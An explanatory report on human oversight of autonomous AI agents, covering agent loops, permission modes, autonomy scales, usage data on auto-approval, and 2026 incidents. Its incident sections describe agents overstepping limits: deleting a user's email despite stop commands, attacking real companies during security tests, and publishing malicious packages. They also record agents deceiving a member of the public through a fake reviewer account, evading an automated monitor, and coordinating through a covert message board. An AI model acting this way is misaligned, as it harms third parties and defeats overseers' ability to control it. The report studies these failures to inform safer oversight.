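# How much human involvement autonomous AI agents need for safe operation under competitive pressure

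## What is an autonomous AI agent, and in what ways can a person be involved?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing and using tools to do things such as run code, search the web or send messages. A chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one, but an agent asked to repair a program may open dozens of files, change some of them, run tests and carry on for hours before it reports back. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, points out that an agent can cause harm directly, while a chatbot mostly causes harm when a person acts on its output.

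Oversight is everything people do to set limits on an agent, watch it, approve or refuse its actions, stop it and review its work. Oversight takes time, because an agent does nothing while it waits for a person. Competitive pressure starts with this delay, because a company or an army may move more slowly than a rival that supervises its agents less. The slower side then has a reason to cut its own supervision, even if it believes the supervision is worthwhile.

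### The agent cycle

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Ordinary software assembles a prompt, the text that goes to the language model. It contains the user's request, standing instructions, a description of every available tool and some facts about the agent's surroundings, such as which folders it may write to. The model then produces either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, for example to list the files in a folder. If the output is a tool call, the software carries it out, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user instead of a tool call. A single request from the user can set off hundreds of tool calls.

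Planning happens inside the same cycle. Codex gives the model a tool for writing a task plan and updating it when, for example, a test fails or a file turns out to be missing. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the guide to a competing programming agent, divides the work into gathering context, acting and verifying. In its example, an agent asked to fix failing tests runs them, reads the errors, searches for the relevant source files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again.

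Agents need oversight while they run largely because nobody writes their sequence of actions in advance. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that testers cannot list every sequence a flexible agent might take, so testing before release leaves gaps that someone has to cover during operation.

The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, supplies the tools, runs the commands and keeps the records. The harness can also enforce permissions. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code, which is a harness, enforces the permission rules, while instructions in the prompt only shape what the model tries to do. A model told not to touch the live database might still try, but a rule that blocks the database command would stop it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) defines the whole system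 as *S* = (*M*, *H*, *E*, *U*), where *M* is the model, *H* the harness, *E* the environment in which the actions take effect and *U* the person or institution that delegates the authority. Changing any of the four can change how the system behaves, so two systems with the same model can behave differently.

### Memory and delegation

An agent has two kinds of memory, its context window and saved files. The context window is the limited amount of text the model can process in one call, and every file and test result takes up some of it. When the window is nearly full, the harness replaces the conversation with a shorter summary, a step called compaction. Anthropic warns that compaction may lose detailed instructions from early in the conversation. A restriction that a user typed at nine in the morning may therefore be missing from the context window by noon, so Anthropic advises users to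 put lasting rules in a separate file.

The other kind of memory consists of notes stored between sessions. A new Claude Code session starts without the earlier conversation, but the harness loads the file of standing instructions and the opening part of a file where the agent saved what it learned, such as the user's preferences. Zhu and Cai caution against grouping together a remembered fact, a task the agent can resume and a permission that outlasts its task just because all three persist. Of these, the leftover permission most clearly needs a person to check it.

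Agents can also delegate work to other agents. In Claude Code, a main agent can start a subagent, which normally begins with a fresh context window and returns a summary when it finishes. The subagent's tool calls stay out of the main agent's context, so a person who follows only the main conversation reads the summary and may never see the steps the subagent took.

### Where a person can act: one task from start to finish

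Suppose a web shop sometimes charges customers twice, and an engineer asks an agent to find and fix the fault. The engineer is first involved before the agent starts work, when setting its goal and permissions. "Fix the double charge in the checkout code" is a narrower goal than "sort out our payment problems". The engineer also decides which folders the agent may change, which commands it may run and whether it has the key to the live payment system. Without that key or a way to get it, the agent cannot refund or charge anyone, even when no one is watching.

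The agent reads the checkout code and proposes a plan to add a check that refuses a second charge for the same order, write a test for it, put the new version online and refund the affected customers. A person can next be involved by deciding whether to approve this plan. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code has a plan mode that normally blocks changes to the source files until the user agrees. The user can approve the plan and either let the agent proceed or review each edit, send the plan back with comments, or rewrite it in a text editor. Our engineer removes the refunds from the plan, preferring to handle them by hand.

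While working, an agent can use an approval prompt to request a person's permission for one specific action. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent reads files freely but stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. An engineer can, for example, approve an edit to checkout code and refuse a command that would delete old order records.

The engineer can watch the agent between prompts, or when there are no prompts, but how much is visible depends on the product. Staufer and colleagues examined public documentation for 30 agents up to the end of 2025 and found that 10 gave detailed traces of their actions with visible reasoning, while 6 showed only summarized reasoning. Twelve either offered no usage monitoring or only notified users when they hit a limit.

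Suppose the engineer sees the agent start to rewrite the sales tax calculation, which nobody asked for. In Claude Code, the engineer can press the escape key to cancel the running tool call at once, or type a correction, which reaches the model only after the running calls finish. That is soon enough to fix an unwanted edit, but too late to stop a payment that is already being made. Staufer and colleagues found that two other products, the browser agents Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, gave users no way to be involved between sending the request and the end of the task.

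When the agent reports that it has finished, the engineer reviews the changed lines and the test output. This review can replace the approval of individual edits. For example, Claude Code has a mode in which the agent edits files without asking and the user reads the changes afterwards. The review protects customers only if it happens before the new version goes online. Even then, it may miss errors, since Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems make errors that people do not reliably detect from the output alone.

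Stopping the agent altogether is cruder than interrupting it. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. They found none for four that ran autonomously (Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n). On some business platforms, the only option was to stop all agents at once or withdraw the deployment.

The last point at which a person can be involved is undoing the work. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before the agent edits it, so the engineer can return to an earlier state. Anthropic says these copies cover only file changes and cannot restore databases, outside services or deployments. If the agent had emailed an apology to every customer, the engineer could not have recalled the messages. An action whose effects nobody can undo is called an irreversible action. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), a paper on designing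 agents for regulated settings, treats reversibility as a property of the action that depends on the tool and on how practical it is to roll back, and separates it from the question of who authorized the action. The email would be just as impossible to recall if a person had approved it. For irreversible actions, human involvement is therefore useful early, in the permissions, the plan and the approval prompt. Watching the agent helps only if the person can react faster than it acts.

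### In, on and out of the loop

Three terms describe a person's role when an agent acts. With a human in the loop, the agent cannot take a given action until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the agent acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. With a human out of the loop, the agent acts and nobody is in a position to step in before the effects occur.

It is safer to apply the phrases to particular actions than to a whole product, because all three can occur in one afternoon at the web shop. The engineer is in the loop for the command that puts the new version online, because it can't run without the engineer's approval. The engineer is on the loop for the file edits, watching them on the screen as the agent makes them. When the engineer goes home and leaves the agent running further tests, the engineer is out of the loop until morning, even if the agent keeps careful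 logs and has a good stop button.

Some writers use "in the loop" less strictly. Mitchell and colleagues apply it to any active participation in a system's operation, including giving feedback and labeling data. They trace the phrase to three fields: aviation, where the human prevents unintended harm; the debate on autonomous weapons, where the human authorizes consequential actions; and machine learning, where the human's responses help train the system. The user of an AI agent has all three jobs while also trying to get work done. The strict sense is closest to the weapons usage, and its practical advantage is that an outsider can check whether an action waited for a person.

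### Five levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives a finer scale. It defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which the agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and it names each level after the role left to the user. Only autonomy varies between the levels. At every level, the model can operate a computer's graphical interface, has tools to browse the web, run code and write documents, and shares the computer with the user. The user always asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT's release in 2022.

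| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans and leads the research; the agent suggests search terms, summaries and code | Direct everything; the agent acts only on request or after approval |
| L2 | Collaborator | User and agent draft a plan, divide the tasks and work in parallel | Edit the plan and take over the agent's work at any time |
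| L3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for the user's expertise and preferences | Comment, pause and request changes, perhaps without a way to take over |
| L4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it needs a password, gets stuck or reaches a consequential action | Choose beforehand which actions need approval, then approve or refuse them |
| L5 | Observer | The agent makes every decision and works around obstacles | Read the activity log and use an emergency off-switch |

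L3 and L4 are the hardest levels to tell apart. In the worked example, an L3 agent may ask what the user wants from the final report, whereas the L4 agent picks a format and asks the user to confirm it. Both consult the user, but an L4 user can easily approve without thinking, which Feng and colleagues list among that level's open problems. They doubt that L5 is worth its risks in most cases. The possible exceptions they give are a sealed environment, where the agent's actions cannot affect the outside world, and work so complex that a user's interventions would make it worse.

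The levels do not correspond exactly to in, on and out of the loop. An L4 user is in the loop for actions on the approval list but may be absent for the rest. An L5 user is on the loop only while reading the log with the off-switch within reach. Feng and colleagues' "user" can also be another AI agent, so a subagent that seeks approval from the agent above it may fit the description of L4 with no person involved.

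Graded scales of this kind go back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely controlling underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Its scale had ten steps, from full human control to full computer autonomy. On one of the higher steps, the computer informs the human only if asked. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's agents by risk, describes the later scales. Parasuraman and colleagues refined the original, the engineering body SAE produced levels of driving automation, and Morris and colleagues proposed "Levels of AGI" (artificial general intelligence) with autonomy as a central axis.

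Feng and colleagues build on Morris and colleagues and do not cite the 1978 report, so their scale descends from it only indirectly. Morris and colleagues name the role of the AI, which rises from tool through consultant, collaborator and expert to agent (*Defining AI Agents*, 2026). Feng and colleagues instead name the role of the human, so "consultant" in their scale refers to the person.

In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Ben Shneiderman objected to one-dimensional scales because they show every gain in automation as a loss of human control. He puts automation and control on separate axes and argues that designers should seek a high degree of both. An earlier refinement by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens points in a similar direction by distinguishing four stages that a designer can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analyzing it, deciding and executing.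 Claude Code's Manual mode fits this model well, since the agent gathers information without asking and stops before it changes anything.

### Autonomy as a design choice

Morris and colleagues expect autonomy to rise as AI becomes more capable. Feng and colleagues see a weaker link between the two, because developers can require a highly capable agent to consult its user before every action and can leave a weak agent to handle simple, well-defined tasks by itself. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to carry out intentional actions. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency but may run all day without supervision.

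In Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, the same model can work with different amounts of human involvement. Anthropic lists six permission modes, and a user can switch between several of them with a keystroke during a session. In the most restrictive mode, the agent must ask before doing anything except reading. In the least restrictive, which Anthropic recommends only inside an isolated container or virtual machine, it may do almost anything without asking. Auto mode falls between these, with a second model reviewing most actions in the user's place and blocking the risky ones. Anthropic has also changed the built-in default for interactive sessions from Manual to Auto, so a user who never opens the settings now approves far fewer actions.

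Staufer and colleagues rated their 30 agents on the five-level scale, and most covered a range of levels. ChatGPT Agent ranged from L2 to L4. HubSpot Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents, was rated L1 to L3 while a person designed the agent and L5 once a change in the data could trigger the agent automatically.

If autonomy is partly a matter of design, some of it should be visible in the code that runs the agent. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* describes a way to score that code for its impact and oversight, which avoids the cost and risk of a live test. Feng and colleagues respond that inspecting code misses how the agent and user interact. They propose a test in which the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, a user gives it basic approvals, then advice, then closer help, until it reaches that rate. The least involvement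 the agent needs to pass determines its autonomy level.

That test also shows why autonomy is only partly separate from capability. A weak agent left alone with a hard task will fail, so capability sets the minimum human involvement that is workable, and designers can choose any level from there up. Anthropic offers Auto mode only with its more recent models.

An agent's autonomy level leaves out much of what determines its risk. Zhu and Cai object that a single ladder of autonomy does not separate three questions: what the system has authority to change, how long its goals and credentials persist, and how directly its actions reach the world. At the web shop, an L4 agent working on a test copy of the checkout can do little harm beyond wasting time. If the same agent, still at L4, had a permanent key to the live payment system, one missing entry on the approval list could cost customers money.

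## How are agents deployed, and how much freedom do people give them?

Designers set the range of freedom an agent can have, and users choose within that range, often by keeping the default. The companies that sell agents hold most of the evidence about those choices. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is one of the most detailed accounts and draws on two sets of records.

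One dataset is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build Anthropic's models into their own software. The sample covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic could not link the calls into sessions, so it had to judge each one separately. The other dataset consists of Claude Code sessions, which Anthropic can follow from start to finish but which are overwhelmingly about programming. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the records, so a Claude model classified them. For example, it scored each API tool call from 1 to 10 for risk and for how independently the agent was acting.

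### How long agents work alone

In Claude Code, a turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed during the study, but the longest turns grew. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat after mid-January. Anthropic suggests that it fell partly because the number of users doubled by mid-February, and partly because people came back from the holidays with more narrowly defined work.

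The rise was smooth, with no jump when a new model came out, so Anthropic thinks that growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed to it. Anthropic also concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It bases this partly on an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic acknowledges that this figure measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent runs, and that it comes from tests in which mistakes have no real consequences. The figure is also a poor guide to how much supervision an agent needs to be safe, because it doesn't measure what the agent does when it fails.

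Anthropic's records of its own staff's use of Claude Code are better evidence. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, success means completing the task, and an agent can do damage while completing one.

### Approving less and interrupting more

Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full auto-approval about 20% of the time, while users with 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions.

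In the API sample, some form of human involvement appeared in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper bounds, because the model that classified the calls sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. One likely reason for the gap is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

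These numbers could mean that people stop supervising an agent once they are used to it, or that they supervise it differently, by watching it work and stepping in when something goes wrong. Anthropic prefers the second reading because interruptions rise along with auto-approvals.

The interruption figures support that reading only in part. Users who approve each command can correct the agent by refusing one. Once they turn the prompts off, they have to interrupt it instead, so interruptions could rise even if people paid no more attention than before. Anthropic adds that experienced users may bring harder tasks, which need more human input. Both curves are averages, so the people who turn off approvals may not be the ones who interrupt. The auto-approval curve includes only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out had averaged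 about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, people most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). The next most common reason was that the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Preventing a dangerous action is not among the five common reasons Anthropic lists.

Claude Code also pauses on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. These pauses help when the model detects that it is uncertain, but a model that is confident and wrong will continue without asking.

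Only 0.8% of the API calls, or about 8,000 in the sample, appeared irreversible. The low share is reassuring about the average action, but an agent on full auto-approval takes even irreversible actions without asking the user.

### Permission settings in the summer of 2026

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic thinks this rate is high enough to suggest that many users click without reading. The rate alone cannot establish that, since most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands that a careful reader would approve too. Forkast reported an earlier figure of about 93%, but the two figures may rest on different methods, so they do not establish a trend.

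Anthropic compares the prompts with plans, 39% of which users rejected. This shows that people push back on some requests, but not that they are good at spotting danger, since a user may reject a safe plan simply because another approach seems better. More direct evidence of inattention comes from an experiment in which most of 1,053 paid testers approved a clearly dangerous command.

The 97% covers only the prompts that still reach a person, and many users have chosen to see fewer of them. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one rule that automatically approves certain shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). That share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

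Many of these rules are very broad. Anthropic found that 5% of users allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed any command that runs a general programming language such as Python. The second kind of rule is nearly as permissive, because a short Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere. If the web shop's engineer adds such a rule so that the agent can run its tests, the agent can also delete any old order records it can reach without asking. Auto mode suspends the broadest rules until the user switches to another mode.

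On August 14, Anthropic made Auto mode the default on several paid plans, and in October it announced that it would extend the change to most of its Claude apps. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a companion post, reports that Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. The change also makes later usage figures harder to interpret. In February, users without approval prompts had usually chosen to turn them off, but that is no longer a safe assumption.

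### What developers say they review

Usage records show what people clicked but not how closely they read. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who used coding agents about this in August and September 2026. Half used agents daily, most used several products, and 79% used Claude Code.

Of these developers, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services. Among developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance in a sample of this size. Wu and colleagues suggest that approving actions is a different job from reviewing code, because a reviewer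 can return to code later but has to predict an action's effects before it happens, in the middle of other work.

In the survey, developers also rated how much freedom they give agents in 11 kinds of work, on a scale from close supervision to independent work. For testing, 53% gave agents high autonomy, compared with 34% for planning. But differences between kinds of work explained only 2.1% of the variation in the ratings, while differences between developers explained 27.6%. The remaining 70% may reflect how individual developers vary their approach from one kind of work to another.

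An agent's freedom therefore seems to depend a good deal on its user's habits. That is worrying if supervision should be strictest where mistakes do the most harm. The 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems reported more approval without close review than other developers for six of the seven types of action. Even among developers who had heard of security or privacy incidents or concerning practices involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

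The survey gives mixed evidence on whether experienced users switch to watching. Of the developers, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. But those who gave agents more autonomy did not report using more safeguards, and they tended to approve more actions without close review. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did. They intervened most often because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65%), and less often because it was about to run a risky or destructive command (34%).

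This fits Anthropic's list of reasons for interrupting. Many experienced users keep supervising, but mostly to keep the work on track, and there is much less evidence that they check whether each action is safe. However, the survey relies on self-reports and did not recruit a representative sample. Approving a familiar, low-risk action at a glance can also be sensible.

Although 83% of the developers said agents reduced their workload, 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. Half said they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Those who agreed more strongly with that statement also tended to feel more pressure to keep up with others. The correlation is weak (0.21), but it is a small, early sign that competition affects how carefully people review code.

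### Other agents and other kinds of work

People are also delegating more to OpenAI's Codex. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues) found that Codex's active users increased more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Over the same period, the share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. Each week, more than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once.

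Running two tasks at once is even more common. About half of Codex users did so in a given day, up from less than a third in mid-April, according to Help Net Security's *Codex knowledge work expands into research, reports, and spreadsheets* (2026). A person running several agents can look closely at only one at a time. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, told Vorwerck that he usually opens three or four sessions and checks in when he needs to. He once left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and found three proposed code changes in the morning.

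Agents are also spreading beyond programming. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that knowledge workers make up about 20% of Codex's more than 5 million weekly users, and that their number is growing more than three times as fast as that of developers. They mainly use Codex for work such as reports, spreadsheets and contracts. In Anthropic's API sample, software engineering accounted for nearly half of all tool calls, while customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each accounted for no more than a few percent. Some calls retrieved patients' medical records, and others placed cryptocurrency trades, though Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real.

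Watching an agent and stepping in may work less well in law, medicine and finance. A developer can run a program to see whether it works, but Anthropic points out that checking an agent's output in these fields may take significant effort. Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has given Claude Code to all 550 of its employees. Its platform engineering manager told Vorwerck that they "don't have to monitor their agents for hours on end anymore", so they now watch less as well as approve less.

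The same manager does not let Auto mode approve messages to other people, and an engineer at the software company Gusto still checks every tool call by hand when working on live infrastructure. Both have a person review actions that are hard to undo. But Anthropic chose these customers to promote Auto mode, so their caution may not be typical.

In some services, people can't realistically check every result by hand. Abnormal AI's *How we average 77,800 agent investigations a day on one shared harness* describes agents that investigate emails for a security company. At one minute per investigation, checking a day's output would take about 160 people a full eight-hour shift.

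### What one company's data cannot show

Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents* that every figure in OpenAI's study comes from OpenAI. Anthropic's usage data also comes from Anthropic, and the August figures appeared in a post arguing for a change to its own product. Neither company can see how people use its competitors' agents.

Anthropic acknowledges other gaps in its February study. It cannot see whether a customer's staff check an agent's work after the API call, and some of the riskiest-looking calls were probably safety tests. The study sampled individual calls, so it gives more weight to agents that make many of them, such as coding agents.

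Usage records don't show whether users were paying attention, which is the most important gap for judging oversight. If an agent works for ten minutes without an interruption, the record looks the same whether its user followed every step or was away.

### One person and a thousand agents

Attention is scarcest when one person is responsible for a team of agents. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes two such projects at Anthropic, both of which produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

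The first project, published in September 2026, took dozens of agents and one researcher 11 days. The agents wrote 13 million lines in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. After early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project, they coordinated through a platform that recorded which statements still needed proof. Anthropic reports in its paper on the project that people occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the theorem.

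In the second project, 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours with no researcher steering them. One agent led and 999 helped, using a shared database to claim tasks and exchange notes. Before the run, people had given them a list of 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the approach and 47 smaller results from the first project. During the run, the software sent the lead agent 19 automatic reminders of the time remaining, each encouraging it to keep going.

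No one person could have followed all this work as it happened. If all the agents were active throughout, they worked a combined 28,700 hours. A person watching one agent at a time for 40 hours a week would need nearly 14 years to see it all. The controls Martin describes were automated. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment with no internet access. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions.

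The task was unusually well suited to this arrangement. The sandboxes limited the damage the agents could do, which is one of the conditions under which Feng and colleagues think full autonomy might be worth its risks. Lean checked the proof, so people didn't have to read millions of lines to know it was correct.

Other large projects lack such a complete check. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents, working without active human intervention, wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. It can build the Linux operating system, a demanding test that still does not prove every line is right. More recently, an Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system, and over 1,000 agents wrote, tested and reviewed the code in eight days, according to TechRadar's *‘It feels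 like working with another staff-level engineer’*. The system starts up and works, but that does not show it is secure, and a person would need far longer than eight days to read the code and find out.

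## What has gone wrong when agents acted without effective oversight?

In 2026, agents failed in four ways that a person supervising them may need to notice: they lost an instruction, worked on the wrong target, went far beyond their task, or copied other agents. Most of the detailed records come from security tests run without some of the usual safeguards, so they are better evidence of what agents can do than of what agents usually do.

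### An instruction that disappeared

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI alignment director at Meta, gave an agent access to her email using OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model act through a person's accounts. In a post reproduced by Willison (2026), Yue explains that she told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which shortened the conversation and dropped her instruction.

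The agent began clearing out old mail. Yue's screenshot shows that at 6:00 p.m. she asked what it was doing, then told it to stop three times in three minutes while it kept issuing commands. She finally stopped it from the computer it was running on. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that emails were lost, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete them. Both accounts rely on what Yue reported.

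Yue had told the agent to get her approval first, but only in the conversation, where an instruction can influence the model but can't force it to comply. A read-only connection to the mailbox would have stayed in force after the compaction. Yue was watching and noticed the problem quickly, but her messages didn't stop the program. A backup would have let her restore the mail, but it wouldn't have helped Chris Boyd, a software engineer whose OpenClaw agent sent more than 500 unsolicited messages, according to a Bloomberg report that The Daily Star cites.

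The test inbox gave Yue false reassurance because it was too small to trigger compaction. In Anthropic's usage data, people individually approve fewer actions as they gain experience, which is a problem because their experience may consist mostly of tasks too short to cause this failure.

### The right name and the wrong company

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a security test and into the systems of Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and datasets. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude models had entered the real systems of three organizations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

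All six were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a target machine to retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises. Neither company knew about the open connection until the review in July, though the earliest of these runs dated from April. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything either.

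In one exercise, the fictional target company shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the target, found the real company online and attacked it in four runs. It got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic's fuller account, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), adds that the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

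In its written reasoning, the model recognized that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, because the name matched and the test network could reach it. The model almost never questioned this assumption. When Anthropic later replayed parts of the runs with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A short correction from a person might have been enough to stop the attack.

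An approval prompt might not have revealed the problem, because the name on it would have matched the name in the task. Someone reading the log had a better chance of noticing it, since the model had written down that the company was real. Blocking the internet connection, which everyone thought had been done, would have prevented the harm without anyone having to notice the problem. A backup could restore the deleted records but not retrieve the copied ones.

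An agent can make this kind of mistake in ordinary programming too. If a web shop's test and live databases had nearly identical names, an agent told to clear the test data could delete customers' orders.

### Pressing on with the task

Claude Mythos 5, a newer model, went to much greater lengths in its exercise. It published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and waited for the fictional company to install it. The model needed an email address to open a PyPI account. It looked for a phone number to get the address, and for cryptocurrency to pay for the number, before finding a free email service. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's leaked credentials to enter a live database.

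Early in the run, the model reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong if the registry were real, but it then decided that it was in a simulation. In July Anthropic largely accepted this, and described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. It changed its assessment in September, after showing fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run separately. The copies judged 79% of the evidence to come from real systems, whereas during the run the model had clearly recognized such evidence in only 1% of its actions. Anthropic now attributes the incident to recklessness and to biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

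Stronger evidence didn't help much. At one point in the replays, it made the model much more likely to write that the target might be real (from about 11% to 88% of replays), but the model took actions outside the test environment about as often as before. An unambiguous statement that the machine was on the public internet stopped the upload by the original route, but in 22% of replays the model still looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

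Anthropic also tested a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when three of its turns came in between. A supervisor's correction can therefore lose its effect within a few steps, so ending the run is safer than giving the agent advice.

Reading the model's reasoning might not have exposed the problem. Anthropic later ran an automated monitor on the transcript, and it missed the incident because the reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated. The same reasoning could mislead a person. Requiring a person's approval before the model acts looks more promising here, since a request to find cryptocurrency to buy a phone number would seem odd in any security exercise, whatever reasons accompanied it. Once strangers had installed the package, Anthropic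 could not undo that by restoring a backup.

SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* describes another case, a January run in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally broke its own target, making the exercise impossible. The agent tried to exit eight times without success, then attacked a third party's machine. A person on duty could have ended the run.

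An internal Anthropic research model broke into a company's application, then stopped on its own after it identified the company as real. It kept going in most of Anthropic's replays, so its stopping may have been luck.

Irregular's tests also led to incidents at other companies, which Willison (2026) has collected in a running list. In OpenAI's case, a fictional target again shared its name with a real website. Meta confirmed that its Muse Spark model had exploited a weakness in another company's systems. Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies in May, and Google said the model ended each intrusion once it identified the company as real. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) quotes Heather Adkins, a Google security executive, as saying the model mistook the sites for part of its test. Google concluded that its safety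 checks had worked, although in all three cases the model stopped only after gaining access.

In late July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave agents internet access for two security challenges. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a stranger's open-source project. A member of the public spotted the malware and posted a warning. The agent denied it, then used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer who had found nothing wrong. The attempt failed, and AISI knows of no resulting harm.

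### Warnings that staff saw

OpenAI staff saw several signs of trouble before the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident to May 12, when an agent in training left a note on an internal server for software packages, asking other agents for a missing file. Many of the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they could all read the server, and it became a message board. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the board and also saw agents reaching the internet without permission.

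On June 27 a security tool raised an alert about the board. On-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On July 4 the agents' activity crashed the server. The security team rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the board, but the people leading the response didn't know the board existed or why it mattered. Testing resumed, and by July 8 the agents had built another board.

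Over the next few days, the agents broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to a difficult security test. Some wrote in their reasoning that this was probably unauthorized but continued anyway. Hugging Face announced a breach on July 16. OpenAI linked the breach to its own agents on July 20, after a new alert.

Live watching failed here because no one person had all the relevant information. The team in May had seen the message board, while the responders in July were dealing with a crashed server and exposed credentials. OpenAI had monitors that read agents' reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It estimates that the current version of these monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

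The permissions also failed, but for a different reason than at Anthropic, where the models used a connection that someone had left open. OpenAI's agents combined previously unknown flaws to get through restrictions that the company had tested.

### Failures that spread between agents

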